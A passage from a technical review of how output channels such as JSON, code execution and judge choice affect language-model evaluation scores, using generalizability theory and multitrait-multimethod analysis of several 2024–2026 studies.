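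If tests had exactly these shares and their methods were unrelated, two tests of the same trait by different methods would correlate at about 0.42. Two tests of different traits by the same method would correlate at 0.26 if the traits were unrelated, and at more than 0.42 if the traits correlated above about 0.37. Many abilities are more closely related than that, so it is unsurprising that published matrices often fail Campbell and Fiske's comparison between same-trait and same-method correlations.

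In a later review of organisational research, published in 2010, Lance and other colleagues put method variance lower, at 18 per cent. They also found that measurement error lowers observed correlations by almost as much as shared method raises them. In the invented example, the two effects nearly cancel for code, where the observed correlation between planning and mathematics is 0.495 and the correlation between the underlying traits is 0.5. The observed correlation is too low in text, at 0.335, and too high in tool calls, at 0.605. So even if the two effects roughly balance on average across many studies, they may not balance in a particular channel.

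These figures come from studies in which people did things such as fill in questionnaires or rate colleagues. They give a sense of scale but are not estimates for language models.

### Generalizability theory

Factor models normally start from correlations or covariances, so they leave out level shifts, just as the original criteria do. Generalizability theory starts from the raw scores and divides their variance into components, one for each source. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 to find how far a score obtained under one set of conditions would hold under others the tester considers equally acceptable.

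Suppose many models take a test of one ability in several channels, with new questions in each channel and scores out of 100. The components below are invented and don't come from the earlier matrix.

| Component | Variance | Typical size in points | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100 | 10 | Differences between models that hold across channels |
| Channel | 49 | 7 | Level shifts, which affect all models alike |
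| Model-by-channel | 36 | 6 | Advantages that a channel gives to some models over others |
| Residual | 15 | 3.9 | Choice of questions and variation between runs |

The theory has two coefficients, both running from 0 to 1, because a channel can do two kinds of damage. The relative coefficient is for ranking models that all used the same channels, so it leaves out level shifts. The absolute coefficient is for decisions that depend on the score itself, such as a safety threshold, so it counts them as error. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives both in a tutorial on language models as raters. For scores averaged over n channels they become:

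relative = model ÷ (model + model-by-channel/n + residual/n)

absolute = model ÷ (model + channel/n + model-by-channel/n + residual/n)

With one channel, the relative coefficient is 100 ÷ 151, or 0.66, and the absolute one is 100 ÷ 200, or 0.50. Half of the variance in single-channel scores therefore comes from something other than lasting differences between models. With three channels, the coefficients rise to 0.85 and 0.75.

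The same components can be used to calculate how much two models' scores must differ before an evaluator can tell the models apart. The usual 95 per cent threshold is 1.96 times the square root of twice the relative error variance. With one channel, the error variance is 51 and the threshold is about 20 points. Using three channels reduces the error variance to 17 and the threshold to about 11 points.

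### More questions or more channels

Evaluators who want a steadier score usually add questions, which reduces the residual but not the model-by-channel component. If a model handles JSON badly, it scores lower on every JSON question, so averaging over more of them doesn't remove the effect. Adding channels helps because a model's advantages and disadvantages in different channels partly cancel.

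| Design | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, standard number of questions | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| One channel, ten times as many | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| One channel, unlimited questions | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Two channels, half the standard number in each | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Three channels, a third of the standard number in each | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Three channels, the standard number in each | 0.85 | 0.75 |

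Splitting the original questions between two channels is better than asking an unlimited number in one. The calculation assumes that the channels' effects are independent, so the gain would be smaller for similar channels, such as JSON and tool calls.

It also assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the channels tested, which makes channel a random facet in the theory's terms. If a company will only use a model through JSON, the channel is fixed, and the model's skill with JSON is part of what the company wants to measure. The relative coefficient for one channel then rises to 136 ÷ 151, or 0.90, from the same data. Kishore considers the higher figure legitimate, but only for claims about performance through JSON.

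Kishore's worked example shows that agreement between repeated runs can make ratings look more reliable than they are. It simulates three language models rating 120 pieces of writing, with four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Repeated runs of a single combination agreed closely, at about 0.93. But when wording and rating model were counted as sources of error, the relative coefficient was 0.74 for one run and only 0.78 for five. Four ratings spread over two wordings and two models gave 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so the numbers illustrate the calculation and are not findings about real models.

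The simulation also included a deliberate bias towards longer answers in all the rating models. None of the coefficients revealed this bias, because a flaw common to every condition looks the same as a real difference between the things being measured.

Estimates from a handful of conditions are also very rough. Kishore estimated how much the three rating models differed in severity at 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An evaluator with three channels could estimate the size of a typical level shift little more precisely.

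### A measured ceiling for judges

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the same kind of limit in real data, with judges in place of channels. A judge here is a language model that grades other models' answers. If one judge favours some systems more than other judges do, the resulting component (system-by-judge) behaves like model-by-channel, and extra questions cannot reduce it. With one judge and unlimited questions, the relative coefficient approaches a ceiling:

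ceiling = system ÷ (system + system-by-judge)

The matching formula gave 0.74 for one channel in the table above. The algebra is the same for Anand's figures, although they are not estimates for output channels.

The main study covered 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt set-ups each. Nine judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, three times. The questions came from three public benchmarks of open-ended tasks and a fourth set that Anand selected because systems scored differently on it. The fourth set used a slightly different group of systems. In all, the study analyzed about 350,000 judgments. Separating the three-way interaction of system, question and judge from random noise requires repeated runs. At first, 99.8 per cent of the repeats came back as exact copies because the service that carried the requests was storing answers, which would have made the judges look perfectly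 consistent if it had gone unnoticed.

| Question set | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

By convention, 0.8 is good enough. When the analysis includes all nine judges, no question set reaches 0.8 with a single judge, though Arena-Hard misses it by a margin that chance could explain. But the nine include a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge accessed by a different route. Anand treats the analysis of the six current judges as the main result, and there only MT-Bench falls short, by a small margin. With 30 MT-Bench questions, reaching 0.8 would take five judges according to this analysis, compared with 25 judges according to the analysis of all nine.

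The scoring procedure also had a large effect. When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions, its 1–10 scale and its reference answers for some questions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material, and the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 fell from 18 to three. With this procedure, either two judges with 30 questions or one judge with 77 gave a coefficient of 0.75.

Asking judges to choose the better of two answers, instead of scoring them, almost removed the ceiling, raising it to 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000). Only 11 systems were in the final analysis, but even the bottom of the interval is above every ceiling for scores. The change altered both the question and the answer format, so the judges' disagreement came partly from the 0–5 format. It also introduced a bias: a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That is larger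 than the median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind, which was 7.0 points.

The results also depend on what counts as a system. When Anand counted the 14 models as the systems, instead of the 42 combinations of model and prompt, MT-Bench's nine-judge ceiling dropped from 0.600 to 0.404. Much of the difference that the benchmark had reliably detected came from the prompt set-up.

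Adding judges and articles raised the relative coefficient more than it raised accuracy. On SummEval, a set of summaries that human experts had also rated, going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement with the experts' ranking, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.596 to 0.710.

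## How much does a required answer format change the score?

Requiring a model to answer in a notation such as JSON instead of free text has changed measured scores by amounts ranging from large gains to losses of more than 50 points. Much of this range arises because researchers use "JSON" to mean very different requirements.

### Early results

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models answered either in free text or in a JSON object with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer. Each score below is an average over several wordings of the prompt.

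| Model | Free text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 | 84.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 |

Scores fell by 24 points on average. Gemini lost almost nothing, while Claude 3 Haiku lost 63 points and fell from joint second place to last. Claude's drop is poor evidence about its mathematical ability, because about 60 per cent of its JSON answers contained errors that prevented parsing. When asked for JSON without specified fields, Claude scored 87.0.

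The order of the fields also affected the score. In JSON mode, a setting that forces a model's output to be valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.8 per cent on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, compared with 56.7 per cent in free text. Every JSON response put the answer before the reasoning, so the model answered before doing any working.

On other tasks the format helped. In a test where models choose a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6 per cent in free text and 84.9 per cent in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode prevented some mistakes by narrowing the possible answers.

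### The instruction and the decoder

Evaluators can ask for JSON in the prompt, or they can enforce it with constrained decoding. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one. Constrained decoding gives zero probability to any token that would break the format and scales up the rest, so a finished answer always parses.

The drawback of constrained decoding is that the software checks only whether the next token is allowed. Suppose a model would start its answer with token A 60 per cent of the time and with token B 40 per cent of the time. The format allows both, but only 1 per cent of the answers starting with A would go on to fit it, while all of those starting with B would. Without the constraint, 98.5 per cent of the model's valid answers would therefore start with B. Constrained decoding still starts with A 60 per cent of the time,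 and then forces the model to continue with text it would rarely have written.

Many researchers therefore blamed constrained decoding for the losses. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested this explanation by running each question in free text, then with a prompt that requested the format, then with the same prompt and constrained decoding. The drop from the first run to the second comes from the format instruction, and any further drop in the third comes from constrained decoding.

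The study covered ten models, four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) and tests of competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. For the six open-weight models, it made 144 comparisons between formatted answers and free text on the three reasoning tests, half of them using constrained decoding. The format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 comparisons and raised it in 4. If formats made no difference, chance would produce about seven significant results, split evenly between gains and losses. Forty of the losses were in mathematics and only six in science, but the science test had 198 questions against 500 for the others, so a loss of the same size was less likely to be statistically significant.

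Writing scores also fell when five models had to write in LaTeX, by about 5 to 16 points out of 100, as graded by another language model. Removing the markup before grading made little difference, so the visible markup alone does not explain the lower scores.

Most of the newer closed models did not lose points when the prompt requested a format. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained between 1 and 3 points on average, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5. Enforcing the format could still lower scores. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics with constrained decoding in XML, because it filled the answer field with remarks about how to proceed instead of doing the calculation. It lost nothing in JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output had concentrated on that format.

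Across the open-weight models, instructing the model to use a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, test and format, 39 showed a significant effect, and 36 of those showed it with the instruction alone. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid answers from 56 to 92 per cent, but accuracy fell from 57.3 to 55.7 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent in free text, so bad syntax was not what caused the lower scores.

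The format instruction seems to matter more than its enforcement because it changes how the model works through the problem. Seventy-one per cent of the structured answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions. Correct answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction, and this pattern was almost the same with and without enforcement. This correlation doesn't show that the change in length caused the errors, since a model that has already made a mistake may also stop early or ramble.

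The decoder also has some large effects that are not visible in the averages. For JSON in mathematics, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points without enforcement and 11.0 with it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about the main cause, using 200 GSM8K problems and three open-weight models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, was in both studies.

| Model | Test | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
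|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Competition maths (Lee and colleagues) | 84.0 | 74.9 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | School maths (Verma) | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | School maths (Verma) | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | School maths (Verma) | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Verma's evidence against the decoder comes mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 25 points when the decoder enforced the format. Verma considers the gpt-oss result noisy, and Qwen3-8B lost only about one point. Lee and colleagues have much broader evidence, so the instruction probably lowers scores more than the decoder does for most open-weight models. But a 25-point loss is too large to dismiss, and the decoder is the first concern for anyone using Llama 3.1 8B.

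Both studies also found errors that could have been mistaken for format effects. Lee and colleagues first scored the mathematics answers with fixed extraction rules, which rejected correct answers such as "10%" where the key had "10". Replacing the rules with a language model judge reduced the average loss from 10.1 to 6.6 points. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27 per cent in free text because its long reasoning reached the token limit before it gave an answer.

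### Hard problems and long schemas

A token limit also explains most of the best-known figure in Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026). Fan argues that a required format lowers a model's score only slightly unless the problem already takes up most of the model's capacity. The main test used 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics dataset.

Fan's JSON prompt required far more than a reasoning field and an answer field: a restatement of the problem, a list of known values, a strategy, possible pitfalls, numbered steps with a check on each, and an alternative method. Because a model might do worse just from having to write all this, Fan added a control prompt that required the same content in ordinary prose. The score difference between free text and the prose control is the effect of the extra content, and the difference between the prose control and JSON should be the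 effect of the format.

| Model | Free text | Prose control | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku's score fell from 88.7 to 52.5 in JSON, but 49 per cent of its JSON answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, and nearly all of those were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0 in JSON, so the loss was 4.7 points instead of 36. That score is also higher than the prose control's score under the original limit. The control matched the content of the two prompts but not the number of tokens needed to answer them. Haiku's result is therefore weak evidence that JSON interferes with reasoning, though it is good evidence that long formats need longer limits.

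GPT-4o mini is the stronger case because none of its answers hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its JSON score only from 34 to 36. Fan also tested the model with other structured-output methods.

| How GPT-4o mini delivers its answer | Correct (%) | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60 | 752 |
| JSON mode, no set fields | 51 | 436 |
| JSON with the long schema | 34 | 852 |
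| Forced function call | 10 | 328 |

A function call is a tool call whose arguments the model fills in. When Fan forced the call, the model wrote only the arguments, with no working before them. When Fan made the call optional, the model mostly didn't use it and scored 57 per cent. So the 10 per cent measures how well GPT-4o mini does hard mathematics with almost no room to write out its working, much like GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the last-letter puzzle.

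With only 100 problems, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The nine-point drop in JSON mode is not statistically significant, but the drops to 34 and 10 per cent are.

The length of the schema (the list of required fields) mattered more than the use of JSON. GPT-4o mini scored 58.3 with only a reasoning field and an answer field, compared with 59.0 in free text in the same set of runs. It scored 47.1 with a schema of medium length and 36.3 with a long one. Requiring only an answer field caused a separate problem by leaving no place for reasoning, and GPT-4o's score fell from 56 to 17 per cent.

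Fan's evidence on the strongest models is weaker. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2 per cent in free text and 91.0 per cent in JSON. That 5.3-point loss is seven problems out of 133, because Opus solved ten only in free text and three only in JSON. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Opus also lost 4 points on graduate-level science, which was not significant either. Combining the two tests gives a significant result, but Fan chose to combine them after seeing the data. A small loss is plausible and, if real, would be a reason not to call closed models immune, but these results don't establish it.

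Sonnet's scores are less stable than the table suggests. In a separate batch with the long schema, Sonnet scored 93 per cent, but two later reruns gave 60 and 63. Fan attributes the change to the provider's service, since Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed steady. That may be right, but an estimate of Sonnet's format effect from the first batch would have been off by about 30 points for the reruns.

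Capacity is also hard to measure. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate in free text, so accuracy can't show which had capacity to spare. Fan infers it from response length instead. On problems both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. This difference fits Haiku's trouble with the token limit very well, but it helps less to explain why GPT-4o mini did badly when it had tokens left.

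### A result of no effect

*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found no causal effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. It addressed a weakness in earlier work by Tam and colleagues. Will Kurt had objected that their prompts were not comparable across formats, and he had found gains from structured output on the same data sets. Yuan and colleagues kept the prompts parallel and varied the role assigned to the model (a chef or a detective, for example) to see whether the instruction also mattered.

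The paper's causal analysis is mostly a set of significance tests on 24 comparisons, one for each combination of eight tasks and three formats. The paper counts 48 because it includes each comparison twice, at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10. At the 0.05 threshold, format had a significant effect in two of the 24 comparisons, when about one would be expected by chance.

Some of these tests could hardly have detected an effect of format, so their non-significant results are not evidence that there was none. One task had only 40 questions, and a rise from 25 to 33 per cent with JSON was not statistically significant. On three others, GPT-4o scored at least 94 per cent in free text, so a format could hardly have raised the score, and any harm would have involved only a few questions.

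These results agree with Fan's on the one point where the two studies overlap. Both tested GPT-4o, and Yuan and colleagues used a reasoning field followed by an answer field. With nearly the same schema, GPT-4o scored 58.7 per cent on hard mathematics in Fan's study, against 56.3 in free text. Among Fan's schemas that left room for reasoning, only the long one clearly lowered GPT-4o's score, to 42.3.

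Yuan and colleagues' results also agree with those of Lee and colleagues for small models. In ten of twelve comparisons with four smaller models, accuracy was lower in the structured format, even after Yuan and colleagues excluded answers that didn't follow it. When they counted those answers as wrong, several more effects became significant. Format failures should count as wrong only if following the format is part of the ability being tested.

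One of their results doesn't fit any of the explanations well. On a task that involves tracking objects that people swap, GPT-4.1, the successor to GPT-4o, scored 98.5 per cent in free text and 85.9 per cent in JSON. Fan would expect no loss here, because the schema was simple and the model had nearly mastered the task. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored no lower in JSON on the same task.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

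If scores drop because models solve and format at the same time, separating the two steps should help. Lee and colleagues asked each open-weight model for a free-text answer, without mentioning a format, and then had it convert that answer in a second step. Compared with answering directly in the required format, this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, test and format, and made 2 worse. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved 43 but made 11 worse, and it did not help with writing tasks. Fan got a similar result within a single response by asking for a free-form solution followed by JSON. Haiku recovered about 80 per cent of its lost score and GPT-4o mini recovered 87 per cent.

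This is the best evidence about the cause, because most of the lost accuracy comes back even though the model, the problem and the type of output stay the same. The models must therefore have been able to solve many of the problems they got wrong in the structured format, and able to write the format, but they did badly when they had to do both at once.

The recovery figures are probably too high, though. Fan's two-step prompt also asked for a much shorter JSON object, so part of the gain may come from the shorter schema. In Lee and colleagues' study, the second step sometimes raised models' scores well above their free-text scores, by 7 points for Qwen3-8B in science. Converting an answer can't do that by itself, so the second step must have given the model another chance to settle on an answer or correct it.

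*Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) tests the decoder more cleanly by reusing the same free-text reasoning and varying only the step that turns it into a final answer. Enforcing JSON at that step raised accuracy on the last-letter puzzle by 1 to 3 points for all six Qwen models. The gains are small, but the results show no sign that constrained decoding hurts accuracy once the reasoning is complete.

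Including a free-text reasoning field in the required format may keep accuracy close to that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In *Prove What You Can* (November 2026), language models filled in an elaborate schema for logical proofs in which every part began with free-text reasoning. Their accuracy ranged from 0.1 points below to 1.4 points above that of step-by-step reasoning. However, the step-by-step baseline used a two-field output instead of free text, and the proof method might have raised accuracy enough to hide a loss caused by the format.

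### Why no single correction works

Requiring JSON can change how models rank, so adding a fixed number of points to every JSON score wouldn't fully correct for the format. On Lee and colleagues' mathematics test, Qwen3-32B leads Grok 4.1 Fast by 84.4 to 78.3 in free text, but Grok leads by 80.4 to 77.6 when the prompt requests JSON. Grok's lead is small enough to be chance, but the nine-point change in the gap between the models probably isn't.

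A percentage correction would be no more accurate, because it implies that the best models lose the most points. But on Fan's hard problems, Sonnet had the highest free-text score and lost the fewest points.

The effect of format is also uneven across models when questions have no right answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that models responding to requests such as "Name a tree" gave more conventional answers on average in a structured format than in prose. However, only six of the 44 models changed reliably when tested individually, all towards the most common answer.

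To estimate a model's free-text score from its JSON score, an evaluator therefore has to run that model in both formats, with the actual schema, problems of the relevant difficulty and enough tokens to finish. Sonnet's reruns suggest that even a correction measured this way may stop being accurate if the provider changes its service.

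## Do models score higher when they answer in code?

Models usually score higher when they answer in code on problems that need a long, exact calculation, and most of the gain seems to come from having a computer run the program. On easier problems, code makes little difference and sometimes lowers the score.

Asking for JSON changes only the form of an answer, but asking for code can change both the language the model writes its solution in (the representation) and what carries the solution out (the executor). In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, for instance, a model that wrote a Lua function no longer had to work out the moves itself. If a model scores higher in code than in prose, writing in a programming language may help it think precisely, or running the solution in Python may avoid errors the model would make carrying it out itself. Comparing prose with executed code can't separate these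 explanations, because the representation and the executor both change.

### Three routes to an answer

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two by adding a condition in between. Each model solved every problem by three routes:

- **Prose:** the model reasons in ordinary language, with code forbidden, and gives an answer.
- **Simulated code:** the model writes a Python program, works through it in its own text, and gives the result.
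- **Executed code:** a computer runs that same program, and the output is the answer.

The model carries out the steps itself both when it reasons in prose and when it simulates running code, although the representation differs. Actually running the same program changes only what executes it.

The study used 40 algorithmic tasks with checkable answers, from arithmetic and sorting to route planning. Each of six models attempted 1,113 problems with three random seeds, which gave 20,034 comparisons between the methods of answering.

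| Route | Executor | Accuracy | Change from the row above (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Model | 17.21% | |
| Simulated code | Model | 17.37% | +0.15 points (−0.30 to +0.61) |
| Executed code | Python | 48.84% | +31.47 points (+29.20 to +33.71) |

Writing in code instead of prose made almost no difference when the model did the working itself, but running the program nearly tripled accuracy. In 33.08 per cent of cases the program produced the right answer and the model's simulation of it did not, while the reverse happened in 1.61 per cent, for a net gain of 31.47 points. So when a model had written a correct program, it got the wrong answer from simulating it about two-thirds of the time (33.08 ÷ 48.84). Chan had attributed the Tower of Hanoi failures to the same problem.

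The evidence that execution helps is stronger than the evidence that representation doesn't matter. A model wrote its program and its simulated answer in a single response, so it may have ignored the program and solved the problem as it would have in prose. Tong and colleagues accept this possibility. They also tested representation by translating programs back into prose and giving that prose to a model as its reasoning. The translations helped about as much as the model's original prose reasoning, with no significant difference. But in a follow-up with Claude Haiku 4.5, the translations did worse in every version, by 4.5 to 13.3 points, depending on how many examples the translator had seen. Either the programs left out something useful or the translator lost it.

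The scores on ten of the 40 tasks are also suspicious, because every route scored zero, including executed code. Some of these were sorting tasks, and it is hard to believe that none of the six models could write a working sorting program. A fault in the scoring or the required answer format seems more likely. These ten tasks contain only 106 problems, so leaving them out would raise all three averages slightly without changing the pattern.

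The tasks were all algorithmic, where executing code should help most. On the hardest class of problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, execution raised accuracy from 17 to 70 per cent. But all three routes required JSON, so the prose was written inside a JSON field. Required formats can lower scores on reasoning tasks, so models answering in free text might have done better than 17 per cent.

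### Do the strongest models still need the computer?

The six models in the main study were small or fairly old: Codestral, Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5. Tong and colleagues also ran a smaller test of two stronger models on 350 problems, but its published percentages leave out replies that the software could not parse. The table also gives percentages that count those replies as wrong.

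| Model | Unparsed replies | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Left out | 42.6 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Counted as wrong | 42.6 | 41.4 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Left out | 52.7 | 73.4 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Counted as wrong | 49.7 | 33.1 | 30.6 |

GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern as the smaller models but gains less from execution. The Opus results are close to useless because more than half of the model's code replies are missing, and counting them as wrong turns its best route into its worst. Leaving them out could inflate its score if it failed to finish mainly on hard problems, while counting them as wrong confuses bad formatting with bad programming.

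*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) provides better evidence on strong models. In its task, a hidden rule made of many small logical terms labels strings of zeros and ones. The model is given some of the terms and 32 labelled strings, and must name the next term. To find it, the model has to cancel out the effect of every term it was given, which is routine work but gets longer as the number of given terms grows. A random guess is right one time in 220.

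| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

(The 44 of 50 counts four requests lost to server errors as failures.)

Koplow and colleagues also tested whether writing the program was enough without running it, using two small Qwen models. Each model first solved a problem with 31 known terms by running code. The experimenters then told it that it could no longer run anything and gave it the next problem. The model still had its working program in context and got three chances to revise its answer, but accuracy stayed at 0.4 per cent or below, which is about chance. This is a stricter test than simulated code in the three-route study, because here the program was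 known to work. It does not show whether Sol or Opus could do better under the same conditions. The task was also designed to require long, exact computation, so gains this large should not be expected on other kinds of task.

### When there is little to calculate

In the three-route study, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 23.3 to 47.1 per cent when a computer ran its code. Using code did not improve its accuracy on school word problems. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested it on 1,000 of them and found 97.9 per cent accuracy when it answered in prose, 97.2 per cent when it wrote a single program and 96.4 per cent when it wrote and ran code step by step. The model seldom gets such arithmetic wrong, so there are few errors for Python to prevent.

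Python can't correct a misread question either. One problem asks how many hours a week someone spends writing to pen pals. The step-by-step method gave 6 instead of 3 on all eight attempts at the original version, apparently because the model counted letters received as well as letters sent. The model got it right every time in prose. The score differences are small, though, and the scores are near the top of the scale. The single-program prompt also made the model start with code instead of letting it think in prose first.

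Running code may improve a model's arithmetic but worsen its reasoning. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), GPT-5 graded the written solutions of models with and without a code interpreter. With the interpreter, the models made fewer arithmetic and algebra errors, but nearly all made more logic errors and unjustified assumptions, and fewer solutions were error-free. A language model's grades are not conclusive, but a test that checks only final answers would not detect this change.

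### The same model, helped and hurt

Answering in code can also raise scores on some kinds of question and lower them on others. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about data that software tools had returned, such as hotel listings and company filings. The data was in JSON, typically tens of thousands of characters long. Models either answered directly or wrote a Python function that was then run on the data.

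The questions were of three types. Extraction means looking up one value, such as the size of a room. Filtering means listing every entry that meets a condition, such as hotels with free parking. Aggregation means combining entries, for instance by counting them. The next table shows how GPT-4o's answers changed when it wrote code instead of answering directly.

| Question type | Right became wrong | Wrong became right | Net change in points |
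|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 14% | 1% | −13 |
| Filtering | 8% | 26% | +18 |
| Aggregation | 2% | 40% | +38 |
| All questions | 9% | 18% | +9 |

This is a trait-by-method interaction, meaning that the effect of the channel depends on which ability the question tests. The average gain of nine points does not match the change for any of the three question types. An evaluator who added nine points to GPT-4o's direct scores to predict its code scores would overestimate extraction by 22 points, predicting a gain where the score fell. GPT-4o's results violate the assumption behind Campbell and Fiske's criteria that a method affects every trait equally.

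Most of the other models followed a similar pattern. Kate and colleagues report that 13 of the 15 models scored higher overall when they answered in code. In their detailed results, the count is 12 when the prompt did not describe the structure of the data and 14 when it did. On extraction, though, 10 of the 15 scored higher when they answered directly.

The advantage of code also depended on whether the models could show their working. In the main comparison, the prompt told them to give only the answer. When the prompt instead asked for step-by-step reasoning, direct answers beat code on aggregation for 10 models, up from 5. Kate and colleagues scored their reasoning experiment by whether a reply contained the right answer, which favours long replies. Even so, part of code's apparent advantage was probably due to models doing worse when they had to answer without any working.

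### A matrix from real models

Kate and colleagues also published each model's accuracy on each question type in each output channel. These figures are enough to build a small multitrait-multimethod matrix, with the question types as traits and the two channels as methods. The correlations below use the results obtained without a description of the data's structure. Correlations between the two channels for the same question type are in bold. The matrix has no reliabilities because Kate and colleagues did not repeat their measurements.

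| | Extraction, code | Filtering, code | Aggregation, code | Extraction, direct | Filtering, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, code | 0.85 | | | | |
| Aggregation, code | 0.84 | 0.89 | | | |
| Extraction, direct | **−0.16** | 0.01 | −0.19 | | |
| Filtering, direct | −0.01 | **0.23** | 0.05 | 0.91 | |
| Aggregation, direct | 0.70 | 0.62 | **0.81** | −0.42 | −0.22 |

The matrix does poorly on Campbell and Fiske's criteria. With 15 models, a skill's correlation between code and direct answers has to be above about 0.51 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only aggregation's is (0.81). Aggregation's correlation is also higher than the baseline correlations in its row and column, which reach at most 0.70, but extraction and filtering don't meet this criterion. Even aggregation fails the comparison within code, where it correlates more strongly with extraction (0.84) and filtering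 (0.89) than it does with aggregation in direct answers. The relationships among the skills also differ by channel. In code, models that do well on one skill tend to do well on the other two. In direct answers, extraction and filtering scores are almost interchangeable, and models that do well on them tend to do slightly worse on aggregation.

This probably doesn't mean that looking up a value in code and looking it up directly are unrelated abilities. Five models scored between 27 and 49 per cent on direct extraction, while the other ten all scored above 80. Scoring required an exact match, with some allowance for differences such as spacing and rounding, so a correct value inside a longer reply counted as wrong. One of the five, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, gave replies averaging 1,044 characters to about 500 questions whose correct answers averaged six characters. These five were also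 the only models that did better on extraction with code.

Without those five, the correlations for the same skill across channels rise to 0.66 for extraction, 0.68 for filtering and 0.86 for aggregation. Much of the apparent method variance therefore seems to come from whether a model gives a bare answer when told to. The three skills still aren't distinct in code, where they correlate at 0.90 to 0.94. These figures come from only ten models, and two weak ones, Granite 3.3 8B and Mixtral 8x22B, account for most of the agreement. Wordiness also can't explain all of the method variance, because the five excluded models all scored above average on direct aggregation.

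### Changes in rank

Executing code raises models' scores and also changes their ranking. In the three-route study, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first of six models when answering in prose but fifth with executed code, while Codestral, a model specialised for programming, rose from fourth to first. Slow programs may explain some of Haiku's drop, since nearly a third of its failures were timeouts.

In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar reshuffling among newer models. They gave 12 models 329 puzzles, such as colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Each model had to produce a valid arrangement or state that none exists. The models worked either unaided or with Python and general-purpose solvers, which are programs that search for an arrangement once someone has written down the rules.

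| Model | Without Python (%) | With Python (%) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 | 1st to 1st |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 66.6 | 2nd to 5th |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 | 5th to 2nd |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 36.5 | joint 6th to joint 10th |
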